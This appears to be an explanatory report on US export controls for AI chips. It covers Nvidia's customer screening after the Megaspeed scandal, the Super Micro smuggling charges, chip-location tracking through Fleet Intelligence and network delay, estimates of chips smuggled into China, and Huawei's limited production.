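Huang also had a conflict of interest. He was in a personal relationship with Alice Huang, and told senators that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. He denies giving her sensitive information about the company. Disclosure would have let the board keep him out of decisions about Megaspeed and have someone independent review its orders. The relationship did not prevent the eventual ban on sales to Megaspeed, but whether it affected earlier checks is unknown. Teter told lawmakers that he did not know about the relationship when he contacted officials about the Megaspeed investigation.

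Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness". In criminal law, the term means that a person believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. No court has found that Huang or Nvidia did this. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that the company is cooperating and that prosecutors do not view it as a target, according to KIOS.

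### What made Nvidia tighten its checks?

Nvidia began screening customers more strictly several months before the scandal became public. By July 2026, it had more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips. Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* relays the Financial Times' account of a new "white list" of customers that had passed tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the companies that would use the chips.

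More than half of the earlier customers failed the first review, although they could make changes and apply again. Many were neoclouds. The result suggests that Nvidia had been selling to many companies it knew too little about. It doesn't show how many of Nvidia's Asian buyers were smuggling, because a customer could fail for incomplete paperwork as well as for evidence of diversion.

That same summer, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud customers signing new contracts anywhere in the world to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Sales staff delivered the instruction verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

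The condition would cost some providers a lot. A Singaporean cloud company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough international customers outside America, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". But Nvidia would lose little as long as other buyers wanted the chips.

TechRadar describes the 51% as a share of the provider's revenue, while BIS looks at who uses the chips in a particular data center. A provider could therefore serve only Chinese customers from one data center and still meet Nvidia's reported condition through its sales elsewhere. Because the instruction was verbal, outsiders would have trouble checking whether Nvidia had enforced it, relaxed it or made exceptions.

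The steps came at different times and probably had different causes:

| Nvidia's step | Date | What happened shortly before | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling to Megaspeed | June 2025 | Commerce asked for sales records, and Megaspeed blocked inspections | Government investigation |
| Cut the list of approved Asian buyers | By July 2026 | BIS issued guidance on Chinese subsidiaries | Law and pressure from Washington |
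| Set the reported 51% condition | Summer 2026 | Officials and Congress were paying more attention to rented chips | Expected legal changes |
| Stopped shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | November 2026 | BIS announced new license requirements | Law |
| Created a board committee on export controls | 17 November 2026 | Huang resigned, and BIS announced its new rule | Scandal and law |
| Announced new compliance and security posts | November 2026 | The board reinstated Huang, and Congress scheduled hearings | Scandal |

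Legal pressure explains most of the steps that changed who could buy chips. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia drew up its white list after pressure from Washington, and that the Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing. The 51% condition closely matches BIS's view that a data center with majority Chinese use needed a license. BIS did not publish that view until November, but Nvidia may have heard it earlier because Commerce was involved in its customer checks. According to Tom's Hardware, the November rule caused the halt in shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

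The scandal mainly changed Nvidia's management. The new board committee has three directors and plans to meet at least four times a year. The company is also hiring a chief compliance officer and has created the post of vice president of global intelligence and national security, whose team will assess the risks of products and customers. These appointments could fix the confusion over who is in charge. They came too late to affect the cuts to the buyer list, which Nvidia made before most people had heard of Megaspeed.

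Critics doubt that the new compliance chief will be independent. Nvidia first said that the officer would report to a board committee, but on 30 November it said the officer would report to Huang and the board. Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told The Straits Times (*Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*) that compliance officers normally report to both, and that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes the management professor John Busenbark, who expects the role to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

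The reporting line matters because of what happened with Megaspeed. A compliance officer may need to stop a sale that Huang, the chief executive, wants, or investigate a customer with whom he has a conflict of interest. An officer whose job depends on him would find that hard. Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its chip-monitoring software, which will give the officer another source of evidence but no extra authority.

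Scarcity made each step cheaper for Nvidia, but it does not explain why the company acted when it did. After Nvidia removed more than half of its approved Asian buyers, it could sell their chips to other customers, and its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was still about twice that of a year earlier. But buyers were also competing for Nvidia's chips in 2024, and Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed while that company was under investigation, which suggests that a waiting list alone does not lead a supplier to screen customers strictly.

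Some analysts expect a glut in 2027. If it arrives, Nvidia will lose a sale each time it refuses a customer, and it could quietly relax a verbal condition such as the 51% limit. It could not drop the November license requirements in the same way, so they would become a more important check on its choice of customers.

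## Can suppliers find out where chips are and who uses them?

A supplier has to know where its chips are and who is using them before it can apply its rules, however strict they are. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center's failure to answer counts against the supplier, but a data center can also give false answers. In 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that nobody could put a two-ton Grace Blackwell rack in a backpack, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). He has since acknowledged the smuggling.

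A supplier can look beyond its direct customers by studying a buyer's documents before the sale, visiting its buildings after delivery, and monitoring the chips once they are running.

### Papers before the sale

A seller can look up a buyer's directors and shareholders in company registers and compare the names with the government's Entity List. This check catches a listed company that buys in its own name. It works less well when the listed company is a shareholder in the buyer, and it cannot show who controls the buyer in practice.

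Searching the Entity List for a buyer's name can miss its ties to a listed company. Aivres, an American server maker, is not on the list, but Asia Times describes it as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS added in 2023. The Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake at 33% and reported that some Aivres servers with Blackwell chips went to Southeast Asia and then to China. A seller that looked up Aivres's shareholders would find Inspur, but would still have to judge whether a one-third owner controls the company. Nvidia responded that it sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with the rules.

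Specialists run into the same limit. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched corporate records for the owners of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation. It found a network of ultimate owners who "may" have ties to China, which is a reason to ask more questions but doesn't establish that the ties exist.

The seller can also ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer names the final user, the place and the purpose. A signed statement makes it easier to prosecute a buyer who lied. Because the buyer can still lie, a careful seller checks the statement against evidence that is harder to fake, such as a lease on a building with enough power for the machines. The largest criminal case so far suggests that a determined buyer can fake such evidence too.

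### Site visits and the Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, referred to as Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

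Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Journalists often misreport that total as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they give for those shipments is at least $510 million, from late April to mid-May 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have room for everything it bought. When auditors visited in August 2025, they allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Prosecutors say Sun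 and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the accused deceived the company too.

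If the allegations are true, the paperwork, the supplier's audit and the government's inspection were all open to the same deception, because each relied on what Company-1 chose to show. The compliance team was right to be suspicious, but colleagues who stood to gain from the sales could get around them. A supplier could make such deception harder by having auditors report to someone outside the sales department and letting them choose which machines to test.

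Testing a few randomly chosen machines is a better check than counting all the boxes. Suppose half the servers in a warehouse are fakes. An inspector who picks five at random and switches them on has a 97% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.5⁵). If only 5% are fakes, the inspector must test about 60 machines for a 95% chance. This works only if the inspector may open anything, which Nvidia could not do at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

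Even an honest count can leave chips unaccounted for. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or in transit, or they could have gone to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said about a month before his Senate testimony that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed. It is hard to see how Nvidia could have done so when there were boxes it could not open.

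An inspection also shows only which chips are on site that day. If someone moves them the next morning, the supplier won't know until the next inspection. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment, but to track chips between visits, it needs the chips to report their location.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's tool for this is Fleet Intelligence. A data center operator installs a small program called an agent on each server that contains Nvidia chips. The agent reads information about the machine and sends it over the internet to an Nvidia service, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change how the server works. The company has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

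Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends, including each chip's serial number, the server's public and private internet addresses, the time of its last restart, and the versions of its main software. The agent also continuously sends measurements such as temperature, clock speed and memory in use. These measurements show whether a chip is busy, but they don't contain the customer's data or models.

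The information about location is weaker than the information about identity. On the dashboard, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which represent physical sites or cloud locations. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the operator places them in a zone, so the zone shows only where the operator says a machine is. The public internet address depends less on the operator's word, because registries link addresses to networks and countries. But a server can send its traffic through a connection in another country, so the address may not show where the server is.

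Identity is harder to fake, at least on new chips. In a process called attestation, the chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a built-in cryptographic key. An Nvidia service then checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values, either daily or on demand. An empty server case can't produce a valid signature, so signatures are much better evidence of the number of real chips than labelled boxes in a warehouse.

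Attestation works only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 can report through Fleet Intelligence but don't support attestation. The chips named in the Super Micro indictment include the H100 and H200, as well as the B200, which supports attestation.

Nvidia announced the software as an optional service in December 2025, then began requiring it in stages. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. The requirement still does not cover American neoclouds or the many businesses that buy servers for their own use.

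Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system now monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Even if these were all B300s, 100,000 chips would be less than 3% of the compute that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not published a deadline for the remaining neoclouds or explained how it will verify locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

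Accounts differ on what Nvidia learns. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says customers don't have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. A Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted the data would ask the users directly. Yet the agent sends public internet addresses to a service that Nvidia operates, so Nvidia's computers must receive at least each server's rough location. The open question is probably whether Nvidia's compliance staff may look at that data without the customer's permission.

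TecnoAndroid describes the tool as a way for customers to prove to BIS inspectors which chips they have and where they are. If the customer controls the proof, an honest customer can quickly show that it has complied, but one that has moved its chips can refuse to show the dashboard. Under the November rule, that refusal would count as a warning sign, so the tool could still be useful.

Smugglers don't have to run Nvidia's monitoring software. A chip that leaves an approved data center stops reporting, but chips that are broken, without power or still in their boxes don't report either. To find diverted chips, Nvidia would have to compare the serial numbers it sold with those that report, then ask about the missing ones. This would be laborious but feasible if almost every customer enrolled. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that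 the software cannot disable chips, so Nvidia could not switch off one that turned up in the wrong country.

### Measuring distance by network delay

Internet addresses and zone labels can be wrong, but no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A trusted server can therefore send a chip a message, time the reply, and calculate how far away the chip could possibly be:

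maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

A server in Singapore, for example, can show that a chip isn't in China without relying on its owner's word. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be somewhere closer, such as the Malaysian state of Johor, which is just across the water and has many data centers.

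Northern Vietnam is a harder case because Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's response within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is on the Vietnamese side of the border. If the response took 3 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China.

The method gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, but no lower limit. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so a nearby chip can appear to be hundreds of kilometers away. A slow reply therefore can't rule out diversion, but it doesn't prove it either, and a supplier that treated every slow reply as smuggling would accuse many honest customers. Using more servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

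Delay can also mislead if the wrong machine replies. A computer in Johor could answer for a chip in China unless the reply requires something that only the chip has. The server should therefore send a fresh random number for the chip to sign and return, using a built-in key that is very hard to extract. The chip also has to sign quickly for the result to be precise, because signing time counts as travel time and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance.

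Nvidia has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from network delay, according to Infobae and Tom's Hardware. In its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia explains attestation in some detail but does not mention timing, so it is unclear whether the version that neoclouds must install measures network delay, or whether it ties those measurements to the chip's signature. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location verification.

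### Who is using a rented chip?

To detect a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia, the cloud provider has to identify the user. Checking the chips' location would not help, because they are where they should be.

A cloud provider's records show who holds the account, who pays and how many chips are in use, and the provider can ask questions if the payer is not the account holder. The pattern of use also gives a rough idea of what the chips are being used for. A large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while chips that serve a popular model are busier when its users are awake.

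A provider can tell little about a customer's purpose from the scale and pattern of its computing use. A video company training a recommender system and a laboratory training a language model can both keep a cluster busy for a month. The November rule exempts the video company's training but not the laboratory's, and providers normally can't see customers' code, so they have to rely partly on what customers tell them.

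Resellers make it much harder for a provider to tell who uses its chips. Suppose a Japanese provider rents 4,000 H100s to a company in Singapore, which divides them among 20 customers. The provider sees one account, one bank transfer and 4,000 busy chips. If the users log in through the reseller's network, the provider can't see their internet addresses either. One of the 20 could be a Chinese developer with 800 of the chips, which is above the export rule's threshold of 758, and the provider's records would look the same as if the reseller had no Chinese customers.

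The provider can require the reseller to check its users and let an auditor inspect its records. The reseller has a legitimate reason to resist, because a provider that knew who the 20 customers were could offer them a lower price directly. An independent auditor could compare the reseller's customer list with the Entity List and corporate records without sharing it with the provider. The audit would still depend on the customer list being complete, and one of the 20 customers might itself be reselling.

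Nvidia reportedly requires cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. This rule has the same weakness, because a provider that rents to a Singaporean reseller could in good faith count the revenue as non-Chinese even if the reseller's customers were Chinese.

### How many chips have reached China?

Investigators have tried to measure physical smuggling either by looking for individual chips in public records or by estimating the total, including chips nobody has found.

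C4ADS took the first approach in September 2026, using Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate filings. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and supplied them through companies without credentials. In the trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

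For an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS read over 100,000 procurement documents and found that the buyers included organizations on the Entity List and large state-affiliated universities.

These records are good evidence that the routes exist but poor evidence of how much moves along them. The shipments averaged about $270,000, roughly the price of a single eight-chip server. The Super Micro indictment covers $510 million of servers over about three weeks, which is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and someone hiding a large shipment is unlikely to put the chip's model number on the customs form. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

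Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates what is missing from the records. David Feith gave the Senate the paper's figure of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute.

Epoch AI reached that number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most, because 100,000 known chips would imply 125,000 in all if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's middle guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This approach gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

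The second approach started with the sellers. It is legal to sell these chips inside China, so dealers there advertise fairly openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied a likely number of dealers by a likely volume for each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers that bypass the dealers, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 chips.

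The table compares Epoch AI's figures with those of two earlier studies, one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents smuggled into China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
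| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI based its dealer estimate largely on the CNAS method. An error in CNAS's reasoning about dealers would therefore probably affect all three.

About nine-tenths of the total from known cases comes from only two, Super Micro and Megaspeed. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro case has admitted guilt, but the allegation against Megaspeed is unproven, and the company denies it. Epoch AI therefore includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. If so, the known total would fall by more than a third, though this would not affect the evidence from dealers.

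If the low end of Epoch AI's range is right, smugglers got some 290,000 H100 equivalents past suppliers' checks. That is almost half of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, was using at the end of 2025. None of these estimates includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

C4ADS blames much of the gap on intermediaries in the supply chain. BIS has told sellers which warning signs to look for in resellers and distributors, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that enforcement is still patchy and that intermediaries need stricter verification requirements. C4ADS also wants chip designers to verify that their products reach only authorized buyers, which would be very difficult without the intermediaries' cooperation.

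### Objections to tracking

Nvidia objects to kill switches because hackers could exploit them. The objection is fair, since a hacker who took over a remote off switch could shut down data centers around the world.

The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't need an off switch and don't have to be secret. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can verify a chip's identity with a read-only program that anyone can inspect. A smaller risk remains because the service gathers the network addresses and software versions of many companies' servers in one place, and anyone who stole that data would learn which companies were running outdated software. A location check alone could work with far less data, perhaps only a serial number, a signature and a response time.

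Customers can trust software that they install themselves and can remove, but this also lets dishonest customers remove it. A check built into the chip would be harder to evade but also harder for customers to trust. Nvidia has chosen software and says its chips contain no tracking hardware.

Some customers see tracking as another burden. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that resells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers there, who had already passed background checks, now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worries about "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. His answer suggests that buyers will put up with tracking when it gets them chips sooner, as it does for clouds that want official partner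 status. They might be harder to persuade if chips became plentiful.

Beijing has also objected. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. After the report about the 51% condition, a foreign ministry spokeswoman asked for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country, Stan reports.

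Nvidia could lose lawful sales in China if Chinese buyers believe that American chips can spy on them. Tracking is unlikely to be the deciding factor, though, since Beijing wants Chinese chips for its own reasons and had already banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers by the end of 2025. The new requirement is aimed mainly at neoclouds in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, which could find it easier to get a license for their next shipment if they can show credibly where their chips are.

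## Do chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers?

Nvidia once supplied nearly all the AI chips in China's data centers. Jensen Huang has said that American restrictions cut that share to effectively nothing, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Supporters of broad sales to China conclude that the restrictions gave the market to Huawei. Their opponents think that Beijing meant to replace Nvidia anyway and that chips sold in the meantime only add to China's compute. Washington has tightened and relaxed its limits several times since 2022, which has left a record of how Chinese buyers and their government respond.

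### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. After BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. The H20 computes much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time reading the weights from memory, so the H20 is better at this work than one would expect from its total processing performance (TPP).

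*Nvidia H20 Chips* (The Hans India, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. That was almost as much as the $17.1 billion Nvidia earned from all its products in China and Hong Kong in the previous financial year. Some buyers may have been stocking up because they expected a ban.

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by private letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia said the government's stated concern was that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement* (2025) reports that the letter left Nvidia with $2.5 billion of H20s it could not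 ship. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* gives Nvidia's first estimate of its write-down, $5.5 billion, and puts AMD's expected loss on the MI308, its own chip for China, at about $800 million.

Three months later, the Trump administration told both companies it would grant licenses. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the H20 limits "a negotiating chip" in trade talks, in which the United States wanted more rare-earth minerals from China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. By then, Chinese buyers had lost their supply because of a letter and regained it through a trade deal, so they had good reason to want a second supplier.

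Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia stopped making the H20, and about 700,000 chips meant for China sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Fortune's *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street expectations* (2025) reports that in late August, Nvidia still thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the political problems went away. It sold about $50 million worth, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China", quoted in The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

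If earlier sales had made Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, the developers should have resumed buying once Washington allowed it. Many probably wanted to, but the Chinese government obstructed them.

### From license to delivery

In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% fee. Officials seem to have hoped that selling it would slow China's drive for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. A company could send China at most one chip for every two it shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to screen their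 own customers, and the US government collected its 25% as a tariff while the chips passed through the country.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Many headlines gave the number of approved chips, but few of those chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers applied for licenses | 3.44 million from Nvidia and AMD | May 2026 |
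| BIS approved | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD | May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Delivered to major Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | November 2026 |

The first two figures come from the committee's records, which HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) summarizes, and the others come from anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. BIS approved up to 150,000 chips for Tencent and about as many for ByteDance, each split evenly between Nvidia and AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) adds that the records mark these orders as "not shipped".

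Deliveries of H200s to China began late. Feith said none had arrived by April, and BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that there had been very few. In August, Nvidia left data center chips for China out of its forecast for the next quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, including H200s and others of the same generation. That was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

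The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in mainland China in October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. At the earlier price of around $300,000 per server, or $37,500 per chip, the stockpile would be worth more than $22 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or CNA's sources overstated the number.

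At the same price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 H200s. That is too few to really test the theory behind the H200 policy, which is that American chips would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei.

### How Beijing rations American chips

Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 in December 2025, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). One proposal would have required companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. Beijing had already banned foreign AI chips from data centers built with state money, but private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run their own large data centers, so Beijing needed another way to limit their purchases.

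By July 2026 Beijing was considering a quota. CNA cites a report by The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models. China would then import American chips mainly for training, the work that Chinese chips do worst.

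ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers that Nvidia can still offer in China, for more than $35 billion. They plan to use the cards mainly to run AI models. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million cards, The Indian Express reports, but one source said Nvidia had warned its partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

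A year earlier, large Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D. They thought it was expensive for what it could do and hoped the US government would soon allow sales of a better one. As that hope faded and computing power stayed scarce, they became more willing to buy a weaker chip. In this case at least, restrictions did not end demand for American products, because Huawei could not supply enough chips to replace them.

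### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100. In computing power, Epoch AI equates Huawei's 2026 output to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

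This estimate is higher than the one Feith gave the Senate in June. At the ratings used in export law, 880,000 H100s equal about 258,000 B300s, while Feith's source put Huawei's output at the equivalent of no more than 160,000 B300s. The numbers are therefore uncertain, but Huawei is far behind on either estimate.

The 879,868 approved American chips would have at least matched Huawei's 2026 output in total processing performance (TPP). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Suppliers had applied to send more than that.

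Memory is what holds Huawei back most. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese manufacturers have only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's chips for 2026 break down as follows:

- About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which limits them mostly to one stage of running a model.
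- About 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.
- Only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

Chinese firms stored more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei has also used foreign processors, as a teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, found dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

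Satellite images provide separate evidence of the shortage. Huawei is building one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's power use from the size of its cooling equipment, and from that the number of chips it could hold. In November the estimate was 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

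Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China has enough electricity to supply the extra power, so Xataka identifies chips rather than power as the bottleneck.

Huawei's shortage also weakens the argument that American companies should sell to other countries because any customer they refuse will go to Huawei. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. He added that it supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei could have more chips to export by 2030 if China's memory production grows as quickly as analysts expect.

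### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a new model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, whose chips it had used to train V3. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek still used Western chips for most of the computing that served its users at the time.

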